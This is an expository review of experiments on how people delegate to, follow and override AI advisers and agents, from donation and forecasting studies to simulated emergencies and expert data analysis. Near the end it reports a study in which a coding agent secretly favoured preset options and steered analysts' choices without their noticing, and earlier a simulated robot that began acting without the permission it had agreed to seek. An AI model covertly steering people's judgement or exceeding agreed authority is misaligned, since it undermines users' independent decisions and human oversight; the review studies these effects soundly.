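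Very different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the agent's estimate, or that half the people ignored it and the other half adopted it completely.

The weight an operator gives the agent's estimate also doesn't alone determine whether they shut the valve. Suppose the utility's rule is to shut the main once the estimated chance of a burst passes 60%. With a weight of 0.25, the operator who began at 40% ends at 50% and leaves the valve open. A colleague who began at 55% and gives the agent the same weight ends at 61% and shuts it.

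### Preference tasks and advice-taking tasks

A preference task asks people to choose between forecasts or forecasters. In an advice-taking task, people make their own forecast, see advice and may then revise their forecast. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, show that these tasks can lead to opposite conclusions. In cue-based forecasting, people predict an outcome from several clues, such as a student's grade from test scores. Earlier research on cue-based forecasting found that people preferred algorithms when they got no feedback on outcomes and human judgement when they did. Research on time series, in which people extend a run of past values such as monthly water use, found the reverse.

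The cue-based studies had used preference tasks and the time-series studies advice-taking tasks, so either the kind of forecast or the task could have caused the reversal. Harvey and De Baets ran a time-series experiment with a preference task, and the conflict disappeared. In another experiment, showing people how accurate the algorithm and the human forecasts were could remove the effect of feedback, which makes sense if people use feedback mainly to work out which forecaster is better.

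Most advice-taking experiments give people advice without letting them choose whether to ask for it or whom to ask. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two forecasting experiments in which people had to request advice from an adviser of their choice. They tended to choose hybrid advisers when these were available, which is consistent with the preference studies. But the researchers found no differences in how people revised their forecasts after advice from a human, an algorithm or a hybrid, and having hybrid advisers available did not improve accuracy. Preferences therefore seem to affect whom people ask much more than how far they follow the advice.

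Charging for advice made people more selective about requesting it, and their accuracy improved more when they requested it. They may have saved their requests for the forecasts they were least sure about, or taken the advice more seriously after paying for it.

A utility company that asks its operators which adviser they prefer could use the answers to predict how often they will consult the agent. It would need an advice-taking task to find out how much the agent's estimates change their own. Neither method measures willingness to delegate, because the operator still makes the decision.

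### Handing over a donation

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two delegation experiments with 5,639 people in total. Participants considered two donations, $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Before choosing, some could delegate the decision to an AI, and others to another participant whose choice would then count as theirs. People who delegated would not learn which charity received the money. Where the donations were real, the researchers carried out the decisions of one participant in ten.

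In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to another participant. All of these decisions could have real consequences. Asking participants which of two donation vouchers to destroy, instead of which charity should receive money, made no significant difference.

The second experiment used samples from Germany and the United States that were representative by age and gender. About half of the participants only imagined the decision.

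| Delegate on offer | Delegated, real donation | Would delegate, imagined donation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Another participant | 15.9% | 20.7% |

People who only imagined the choice also preferred the AI to another participant, but by about 5 percentage points instead of 14. The hypothetical question gave too low a rate for the AI and too high a rate for the human. Averaged over both delegates, the real and imagined rates were almost the same (22.8% and 23.3%), so a researcher who looked only at the average would have missed the bias.

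Delegation to the AI fell from 29.7% to 25.9%, or about 13%, when the decision was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech write that people were 40% less likely to delegate to the AI, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.60, which compares the change for the AI with the change for the human. Making the decision hypothetical multiplied the odds of delegating to the AI by 0.83 and to a human by 1.38, and 0.83 / 1.38 is 0.60.

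The real and imagined versions also differed in procedure. People with a real donation either clicked a button to delegate or clicked "Next" and had 20 seconds to choose a charity themselves. People with an imagined donation ticked one of two statements and knew that they would not have to choose a charity afterwards. These differences may have changed the overall level of delegation, but they were the same for both delegates, so they are less likely to explain why real consequences raised delegation to the AI and lowered it to a human.

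### Beliefs that suit the decision

After the decision, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with three statements about AI's ability to make such choices. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imagined. Among people who could delegate only to a human, it was 2.47 in both cases.

Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-serving belief. Someone who wants to avoid a hard choice has a reason to think the AI would choose well, because delegating then looks responsible instead of evasive. That reason is stronger when a real child's health is involved, and absent when no AI is on offer. The researchers could compare ratings across the groups because they had assigned people to them at random. People who delegated to the AI rated it about 0.73 points higher than people who didn't, but this comparison is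 much less informative because they may have thought highly of it beforehand.

A less cynical explanation is that people in the real condition knew a university was prepared to let an AI allocate actual donations, and could reasonably infer that the AI was competent. People judging an imaginary AI had no such reassurance. Participants' ratings of AI's abilities count against this explanation. A rise in ratings of how far AI can plan and think ahead would fit an inference about competence, but those ratings hardly changed. Ratings of how far AI can feel emotions such as compassion rose instead, from 1.70 to 1.83.

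These shifts are small, and even the highest average capability rating is below the midpoint of the scale. A researcher could test the explanations by telling some people that they must allocate their own donations but that an AI will allocate other participants' donations. If these people's ratings also rose, the inference would be the cause, since they would have nothing to excuse.

In the first experiment, 44% of the people who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision, compared with 4% of those who delegated to a human. The researchers hadn't told anyone that the AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves. The people who expected it to decide better were therefore relying on an imitation of the same people they might have delegated to had they been in the other group.

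### What people give up to stay in charge

Most people kept the donation decision whoever the delegate was. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, found the same reluctance to delegate in two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Each participant stated their willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both agents, even when they knew that the agents performed better than they did, but were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that much of what looks like distrust of algorithms may be a general wish to make one's own decisions.

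In an earlier paper, *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf put a price on that wish. They varied how much money people gained or lost by ceding control to an algorithm, and had people choose whether to do so at each price. In an invented version for the valve, an operator earns €10 for each correct decision and is right 70% of the time, while the agent is right 80% of the time.

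| Adjustment for letting the agent decide | Expected earnings, agent decides | Expected earnings, operator decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €2 deducted | €6 | €7 |
| No adjustment | €8 | €7 |
| €2 added | €10 | €7 |

An operator who cares only about money would decide for herself in the first row and let the agent decide in the others. One who lets the agent decide only in the last row has turned down an expected €1 to stay in charge, and a menu with more rows would show how much more she would give up. Unlike a forced choice, the menu measures how strongly people want control as well as whether they want it.

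The price of keeping control can partly reflect a mistaken belief, though. An operator who wrongly believes that she is right 90% of the time would keep control in the middle row even if she didn't value control for its own sake. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf therefore compared people who had information about the algorithm's performance with people who didn't, and found that the information made people more willing to rely on the algorithm at some prices.

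Other evidence suggests that some people do value control for its own sake. Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose*, measured how much people value making a choice themselves when doing so brings no practical benefit. A majority valued it, while a substantial minority preferred not to choose. People in that minority seem likely to delegate a donation to anyone who would take it, but their preference doesn't explain why more people delegated to the AI than to a human.

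### Adviser, coach or delegate

The bargaining games in *Choose Your Agent* allow a comparison between the kind of AI help people say they want and the kind they use. Zhu and colleagues had people trade coloured chips in groups of three for a bonus that depended on their gains and averaged $4.50. In one game, an AI adviser proposed each move and the player could change it. In another, an AI coach commented on the player's own plan. In a third, an AI delegate made the move and the player could not veto it. Players could decline the help on any turn.

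| Kind of help | Would choose it for another game | Used it when making offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser | 44.0% | 54.9% |
| Coach | 15.2% | 43.4% |
| Delegate | 19.3% | 48.5% |
| None | 21.4% | not applicable |

More than twice as many people preferred an adviser as preferred a delegate, but use of the two in the games differed by only about six points. The two columns measure different things. People had to choose one favourite after playing but could use the help in every game, so a strong preference for the adviser is compatible with frequent use of the delegate.

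Using the adviser also cedes less control. Players who asked it for an offer submitted its suggestion unchanged 70.6% of the time, so the adviser's proposals made up roughly 39% of all offers in those games. The delegate's proposals made up 48.5% of offers in the games where it was available. By this measure, people let the AI's decision take effect more often with the delegate, even though fewer of them wanted it.

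Zhu and colleagues argue that people prefer the help that benefits them less. Groups with access to the delegate gained 0.084 more than groups without AI in an earlier study, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gain. Groups with an adviser or a coach didn't gain reliably more than those earlier groups. But the delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant after correction for the three comparisons (p = 0.10), and the estimated gain for individuals was smaller and less certain. Players in the delegate games who never used the delegate for offers did slightly better than those who did, perhaps because better players chose to play for themselves.

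The researchers also had not told players how good the AI was. Someone who doesn't know whether an agent can bargain has good reason to want to see its offers before they go out. The preference for an adviser might weaken if players first saw the agent's record, as the effect of feedback did in the forecasting experiments.

### Muting an AI teammate

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied how the same people delegate and take advice in quiz matches. They formed teams from 23 experienced quiz players and 16 AI agents, and recorded 387 delegation and 1,440 adoption decisions over 24 matches. Players were not paid for each decision, but the top three teams in each of two tournaments won gift cards worth $50 to $150.

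In one part of the game, any player, human or AI, could interrupt a question to answer it. After a wrong interruption, the team lost points and could not try that question again. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game, which makes leaving it unmuted a form of delegation. One AI lost its right to interrupt after answering "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ. In the other part, the human players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. A muted AI still provided suggestions in this part.

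Teams muted their AI teammates between 30% and 100% of the time, depending on the theme of the round. When they had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. Taken separately, the muting would suggest that these players distrusted AI, and the final answers that they relied on it heavily.

Both behaviours were mostly sensible. AI teammates got 29.4% of their interruptions wrong, compared with 20.0% for humans, and by the researchers' estimate eight of the nine teams earned more by muting the AIs than they would have by leaving them active. When the teams had time to discuss the suggestions, their accuracy rose from 42.8% on first answers to 81.7% on final answers, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI. The teams' willingness to rely on AI depended on whether they could check its answer before it counted.

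Teams muted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. In the advice stage, they rarely rejected a correct AI answer when their own was wrong (about 4% of opportunities) and even more rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong one (under 2%). But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time according to the longer version of Gor and colleagues' paper, and 60.7% according to the abstract of the conference version.

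The study had 23 players, too few to support many conclusions about people in general, and quiz enthusiasts have an unusually good sense of what they know. The teams also discussed their decisions, whereas an operator alone at night has nobody to consult.

### Choices under an AI's prediction

An AI can influence a decision without giving advice or making the decision itself. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapted Newcomb's paradox, a decision theory puzzle about choosing after somebody has predicted the choice. Participants could take only Box B or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Since the prediction had already been made, taking both boxes earned $1 more than taking only Box B, whatever the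 AI had predicted. Taking only Box B makes sense only to people who see their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted.

In the first two studies, participants received what was in the boxes they took. When a random device filled Box B, 26% of people took only that box in the first study and 15.3% in the second. When the researchers said that an AI had predicted the choice, 41% did so in the first study and between 42% and 45% in the second. The AI had made no predictions, and participants had received no information about its accuracy.

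The third study, with 303 people, was hypothetical. Participants earned a fixed fee for reading three scenarios. In one, a company offers a job only if it has predicted that the candidate will not interview elsewhere, and declining the other interview is equivalent to taking only Box B. People made such choices in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI made the prediction and 36.6% when a human expert did.

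An AI's prediction affected both paid and imagined decisions, with an increase of 15 points in the first paid study and 16 points in the scenarios. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the scenarios differed from the box game in much more than payment. The version of the job scenario without a prediction still referred to "this prediction", which may have confused some readers. Only the scenarios included a human predictor, so we can't tell from this study whether a human expert would have more influence than an AI when money is at stake.

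None of these participants handed a decision to the AI. The results show that people may let an AI's supposed knowledge influence their decisions while keeping formal control. A question about letting the agent decide would not measure this influence.

### Why surveys find more reluctance

In 2023, 6.7% of answers in the Swiss survey favoured AI deciding alone, while 29.7% of people in the donation experiment delegated a real moral decision to an AI. This difference is partly because most people in the Swiss survey chose arrangements in which humans and AI both took part, whereas people in the donation experiment could only delegate or decide alone.

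Payment explains little of the difference. When the donation was hypothetical, 25.9% of people would have delegated it to the AI, and making it real raised that share by less than four percentage points. Larger stakes might have a larger effect, since the donations were small and the money wasn't the participants' own.

The comparator matters more. People delegated a donation to an AI more readily than to another participant, but most preferred to decide for themselves. In the scenarios by Naito and Shirado, a human expert had more influence than an AI. Survey questions about medical diagnoses or prison releases usually make people think of a doctor or a judge, and an AI compares much more favorably with a stranger from an online panel. Logg and colleagues likewise found that people chose a model's estimate over another participant's more often than over their own. Studies that compare an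 AI with a fellow participant therefore don't contradict surveys that compare it with a professional.

The task matters too. People preferred human forecasts on politics and algorithmic ones on economics, but they were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a human in both forecasting and hiring, even though hiring involves judging people, which many would consider a human skill. In *Algorithms in selection decisions*, by Rabinovitch, Budescu and Bereby Meyer, 1,077 people across five studies made selection decisions from a test that irrelevant attributes had distorted. They failed to correct for the distortion on their own, and the subtitle describes algorithms as "effective, but unappreciated". This could be consistent with the delegation results, because people can use an AI less than they should and still use it more than a human.

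An algorithm's goal can affect people's willingness to delegate as much as the subject of the decision. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a page from the Swiss research institute TWI Kreuzlingen, describes an experiment on choices between lotteries. Most people delegated to an algorithm that maximised the expected payout, and clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to choose as they would have. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not the main reason. When a vignette refers only to "an AI agent", respondents have to guess whether it follows their wishes or a fixed goal.

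Relief from responsibility is the most appealing explanation for the donation results and the hardest to confirm. People who delegated rated their own responsibility lower, by 0.76 points out of 5 on average, and the reduction was larger when they delegated to an AI. But people who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to delegate, so this doesn't show that delegating brought relief. If relief were the whole explanation, real consequences should have increased delegation to humans too, but they reduced it. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people find it hard to justify passing a moral choice to a random stranger, whereas they can tell themselves that a machine knows better. The reasons people gave in the first experiment are consistent with this, since 44% of those who delegated to a human mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 19% of those who delegated to the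 AI. People may also avoid admitting this motive when they have a better-sounding one.

The person's role may explain much of the remaining difference. Surveys mostly ask people to judge, as citizens or patients, whether AI should decide about others or about them. The paid experiments make them the decision-maker, who has to do the work and bear the consequences of the choice. Hüholt and Szech cite a study of fictional layoffs by Freisinger and Schneider, in which people deciding on their own behalf were more willing to delegate to AI than people deciding for someone else, while the people affected preferred a human to decide. That study was hypothetical, so a person's role can affect their answers even without real stakes.

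No single study has varied all of these things. For the valve, a researcher could cast some participants as the duty operator and others as residents whose water is at risk, and ask them to choose between the agent and their own judgement, a colleague's or a senior engineer's. Half the participants in each combination would make the decision in a paid simulation and half would only imagine it. That makes 2 x 3 x 2 = 12 groups, and with 400 people in each, the margin of error on a single group's percentage would be about 5 points. Residents could not shut the valve themselves, so in the paid simulation they would have to vote on who controls it, and the operators would have to follow the result.

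## Following and overriding machines in simulated emergencies and missions

People who delegated a donation or muted an AI teammate risked only a few dollars or points. An operator who disagrees with an agent about a burst main has to decide with an alarm sounding and other work waiting. Researchers get closer to those conditions with staged emergencies and simulated missions, where the outcome depends on what a person does or fails to do.

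### A robot in a smoky building

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), the most realistic of these experiments, made people think a building might be on fire. A robot first guided each participant in an ordinary task. The researchers then set off alarms and released artificial smoke. Participants could go where the robot directed them or leave another way, such as the route they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it guide them badly.

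Paul Robinette says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that his team had expected only some people to follow the robot in a simulated emergency. The headline compares robots with human rescuers, but the experiment had no human guide. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave the way they had come in.

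In the same group's earlier virtual studies, by contrast, people who had seen a robot make mistakes tended not to trust it afterwards. Anyone relying on those studies would have wrongly predicted that people would stop following a bad guide, just as Milgram's students expected far more defiance than he found.

The two settings differed in more than realism, however. People in the building stood near an actual machine, and they may have assumed that researchers wouldn't let their robot lead anyone into danger, or some may have guessed that the smoke was harmless. Following the robot would then show trust in the university more than in the robot. The sample was also small. If all 13 people who had seen the robot fail followed it, the true share of such people who would do so could still be as low as about 75%.

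The result nevertheless points to a weakness in any vignette that mentions an agent's record. Including a sentence such as "the robot took you the wrong way earlier" signals to respondents that the mistake matters. In the corridor, nobody reminded participants of the mistake, and they were also dealing with smoke. A respondent who reads that the valve agent was wrong in 30 of its last 100 alarms may likewise give that fact more weight than an operator would at night.

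### Advice on whether to fire

Alan Wagner, who worked on the evacuation study, later helped test whether people would follow a robot's advice to kill. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024; not the Holbrook who analysed the Gallup surveys) simulated drone strikes with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemy fighters or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. After the robot gave its opinion, participants answered again and decided whether to launch a missile.

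The stakes were imaginary, but the researchers reminded participants that mistakes could mean the suffering and death of children, and they reported taking the task seriously. Overriding the robot took no effort. When it introduced itself, the robot said that it could be wrong and that the final decision was the participant's. Its opinions were random, and it contradicted the participant in half of the trials.

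When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. They almost never did so when it agreed. Accuracy in the laboratory fell from 72.1% on first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Online it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. These percentages are shares of decisions, not of people.

Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI, and suggest that participants might have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. That would have been very hard, because two independent observers who are each right 72% of the time will disagree in about 40% of trials, or roughly five in 12, and the random robot disagreed in six of 12. Participants also never learned which answers were correct. Online, they rated the robot as better at the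 task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 out of 5), and anyone who believes that should usually defer to it. Their mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was competent.

People mostly gave way when they were unsure. In the laboratory, participants who reversed a decision had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not. Participants were also less likely to reverse a decision when they had first identified civilians, so the preference for caution that complicated the valve item appears here too.

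In a laboratory study of 135 people, a life-size robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot projected on a screen. This makes it less likely that people followed the evacuation robot because it was physically present, but the two tasks were very different and the sample was too small to rule out a small effect.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

The drone study had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people defer to machines in particular. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) included both human and AI advisers. Its participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries, used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation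 from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. Their answers had no consequences outside the survey.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 58% and 67% in the drone study, because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant. The advice was right or wrong at random, so about half of it must have contradicted the participant's first answer. If every change followed a contradiction, people changed their answer after about 46% of contradictions, and that is the most the rate could be. Another way to compare the studies is to average the drone results over agreement and disagreement.

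| Participants | Task | Changed after contrary advice | Changed after any advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 135 in a laboratory | Drone strike | 58% | 30% |
| 423 online | Drone strike | 67% | 35% |
| 9,000 adults in nine countries | Aircraft | 46% at most | 23% |
| 236 West Point cadets | Aircraft | 28% at most | 14% |

Time pressure doesn't explain the pattern, because people deferred more often in the drone task, where they could deliberate as long as they liked. Within the aircraft task, the rate of changed answers was only about 3 percentage points higher in the harder rounds. Those rounds always came last, so practice or fatigue may also have affected the figure.

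The kind of adviser mattered less than one might expect from surveys about who should decide. People changed their answers most often for the human if the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", but more often for the AI if the adviser was still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on the AI rose and then fell with people's knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, but the differences in reliance are modest, and people with different backgrounds also differ in other ways.

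It is hard to say how much of this reliance was excessive. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, people got 53% of the aircraft right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses no accuracy by following advice of unknown quality.

The cadets in the table come from a repeat of the experiment at the US Military Academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison group changed 23% of its answers and the cadets changed 14%. Elsewhere the paper gives lower rates, 11.6% and 6.5%, in a similar ratio. By the lower count, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference.

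Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI make cadets better calibrated. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They identified 77% correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had more reason to rely on their own judgment. The civilians had also answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT was released.

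A general trust questionnaire would not have revealed the difference in behaviour. On the study's 0-to-1 index of trust in AI, cadets scored 0.61 and civilians 0.59. A more specific question, whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, did separate the groups. Among civilians, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, disagreement exceeded agreement by 7. One comparison between two groups can't establish that specific questions predict behaviour better, but it is a good reason to ask operators about the agent's accuracy on burst mains instead of their trust in AI.

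### Feeling in control

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, tried to measure control itself. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Meaningful Human Control in Human–AI Teaming*, had 21 people without medical training play a physician in a pandemic. Patients arrived quickly, and the simulated hospital had only three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Each participant sorted 16 patients alone, then did so again under three divisions of work, in random order:

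- The agent gave information and advice, and the participant decided.
- The participant and the agent divided the patients between them.
- The participant's values and the guidelines shaped the agent's instructions in advance, and the agent then sorted every patient itself.

The researchers distinguished subjective control (whether people feel in control), normative control (whether the team's decisions follow the official guidelines) and moral control (whether the decisions match the person's own values). In the third arrangement, participants had no say once the agent started work. Their ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably between the arrangements, and neither did their satisfaction with the decisions. With usable control ratings from only 19 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. But if participants' feeling of control had closely followed their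 power to decide, their ratings should have been clearly lower in the third arrangement.

Compliance with the guidelines did vary, and was highest when people divided the patients with the agent and lowest when people worked alone. Van den Bosch and colleagues take the better compliance in the first two arrangements as evidence that participants had more control there than when the agent worked alone. But people had the most control when they worked without the agent, where compliance was lowest, so the measure seems to reflect how much useful help people had at least as much as how much control they had. Van den Bosch and colleagues call it a weak measure, since a team can follow the rules by coincidence. Also, a single expert judged each patient, without considering how many beds were free.

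To measure moral control, the researchers asked participants before they met the agent whether age, gender, marital status or profession should affect who gets a bed. The answers had no detectable relationship with participants' decisions in any arrangement. The researchers attribute this to the direct questions, which probably didn't make people think hard enough about their values. This is a problem for the third arrangement, in which the agent used those same answers.

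Participants felt less moral strain when the agent decided alone. This is better evidence of relief than the donation experiments provided, because here the researchers decided when the agent took over. But participants also liked the task less in that arrangement and found it less believable, so some of the relief may be a lack of involvement.

### Agents that stop asking

In all these experiments, people knew who was supposed to decide. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined what happens when an agent breaks an agreement about who decides. Thirty people each led a simulated search-and-rescue mission with two robots, one that searched for victims by itself and one that followed instructions. At first, the searching robot asked the participant before using the second robot. After about four minutes, it began using the second robot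 without asking.

The searching robot then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also reduced its own autonomy, and a new button let them forbid it to call on the other robot. Nine of these 15 people used the button, but most of them later withdrew the ban, some more than once. Judging by the number of presses, only four people still had a ban in force at the end, and the other 11 left the robot free to call on the other robot, which had supposedly violated their trust.

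Average trust fell during the mission in both groups, from about 66 to 59 with the promise alone and from about 64 to 55 with the promise and the button. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. Kroon's design also can't show that the robot's behaviour caused the fall, because the robot broke the agreement with every participant. A technical fault also made the simulation run up to ten times more slowly by the end, which probably annoyed participants.

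Some participants seem not to have noticed or minded the change. One wrote that the robots "acted and performed 100% on my decisions". Another said that full control wasn't necessary as long as the robots reported what they were doing. If asked about feeling in control, the first person would have reported being fully in charge of a robot that had stopped asking permission. By contrast, one participant felt that control could be taken away at any time because the robot sometimes went silent, although the silence could mean it was waiting for an answer.

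People also differ greatly in how much control they take when the choice is theirs. In Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, 60 people each flew a simulated reconnaissance aircraft while an AI agent flew another. They had to identify targets without losing either aircraft, and the best fifth of players earned a 25% bonus. At any moment, a player could let the agent set its own priorities, choose its priorities for it, or send it to a particular spot.

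All groups spent more than 70% of the time in the middle setting, which resembles the preference for mixed arrangements in surveys. But seven people steered the agent from point to point so persistently that they neglected their own aircraft, and they often took heavy damage or failed the round. Others sent the agent no commands in four rounds. Overall, the level of control made no significant difference to the score.

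Practising with the agent led people to let it set its own priorities more often, especially in the first two rounds. Some of those who hadn't practised avoided that setting because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment when points were at stake. An operator who has never worked with an agent may likewise tick "override it" out of caution about something unfamiliar, and a few practice shifts could change that answer.

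### What a simulator would add to the valve item

In a simulator, doing nothing can have consequences. If the valve shuts after thirty seconds unless somebody vetoes it, an operator who freezes cedes control without deciding to, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did. The vignette can't capture this, because a blank answer only counts as missing data. For the same reason, the players who never sent a command would be hard to detect with a questionnaire.

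A simulated emergency can also add workload, which might lead operators to leave more to the agent or, like the seven players, to use up their attention steering it. A researcher could test this by giving some operators one alarm and others four, while keeping the agent's number of mistakes the same.

No simulator can put patients at risk, and an unannounced fake emergency can surprise each person only once. In the drone task, someone who fired on civilians moved on to the next trial without finding out. Participants in these experiments also didn't face an inquiry or risk losing their job over a wrong decision. It isn't obvious how such accountability would change their behaviour. It might make operators check the agent more carefully, but it might also make them more willing to let a doubtful decision stand, as the blame ratings for overriding an automated car suggest.

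Part of this would be easy to add. Before the shift, a researcher could tell half of the operators that they will have to explain each decision to their own supervisor afterwards, and then hold those meetings. The difference in vetoes between the two halves would show how much expecting to answer for a decision changes it, whereas people reading a vignette can only imagine having to do so.

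## What people do with AI agents in real work and daily use

Professionals who delegate work to an AI agent usually expect to keep the important decisions, according to *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic. They expect the agent to write the code and do the calculations while they decide what to measure and what to recommend. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this expectation in an experiment reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026.

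In one experiment, 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, assessed an advisory programme for farmers at a fictional cooperative. Each analyst worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and recommended whether to expand the programme or close it. The analysis required four choices of method on which competent people could differ, such as whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue honestly for that option and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

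The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time by chance, so a better measure of its influence is how much more often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points. The simplest explanation is that in 72% of cases the analyst would have followed the agent whichever option it favoured. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and half of those choices happened to match the agent's.

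The agent also favoured a final recommendation, but this had less effect. When it favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't, and that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But predictions based only on the agent's preferences on the four choices of method were right for 82% of the recommendations to expand or close, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The choice of method affected the estimated benefit, which the analysts compared with a threshold set by the cooperative's board. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the agent could influence the recommendation without arguing for it.

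### Control ceded without notice

After the task, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their choices accurately. When they explained those choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, reports that nobody suspected the agent had a preset preference. *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, from the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, adds that the agent influenced people who considered the recommendation their own about as much as it did the others.

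These analysts weren't necessarily wrong. *Studio Anthropic*, from the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, objects that following a sound argument doesn't amount to giving up one's independence, and people can reasonably call a conclusion their own if an argument persuaded them of it. But they can't know whether the opposite argument would have persuaded them too, because each of them heard the agent make only one case. Judging how much the agent influenced them would require a comparison with something that never happened. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, likewise concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

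The valve item has a different problem, which is that it tells respondents they disagree with the agent, while many of the analysts never reached the point of disagreeing. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Suppose the agent at the water utility reports that falling pressure at three sensors suggests a burst main. The duty operator checks the sensors, agrees and lets the valve shut, without considering that a fire crew might be drawing water from a nearby hydrant. She may have sincerely told a survey that she would override an agent she disagreed with, but that answer doesn't predict what she does here, because she agrees with the agent. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes the same effect in writing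 with AI, where people can reject every suggestion and still end up thinking about different questions.

People may be especially easy to influence when they would otherwise have no answer. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people could answer hard questions or say they didn't know. Deliberately wrong AI suggestions made them much less likely to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly.

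Having an opinion beforehand gave the analysts only a little protection. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other side, and in 6% when it agreed with them. Experience, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. But the experiment had 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate relationship between these factors and the agent's influence.

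Researchers could detect this kind of influence with a questionnaire that randomly varies the agent's recommendation and then asks respondents for their own decision. As with option order, they would have to compare the groups, because no single person's answer would reveal the effect.

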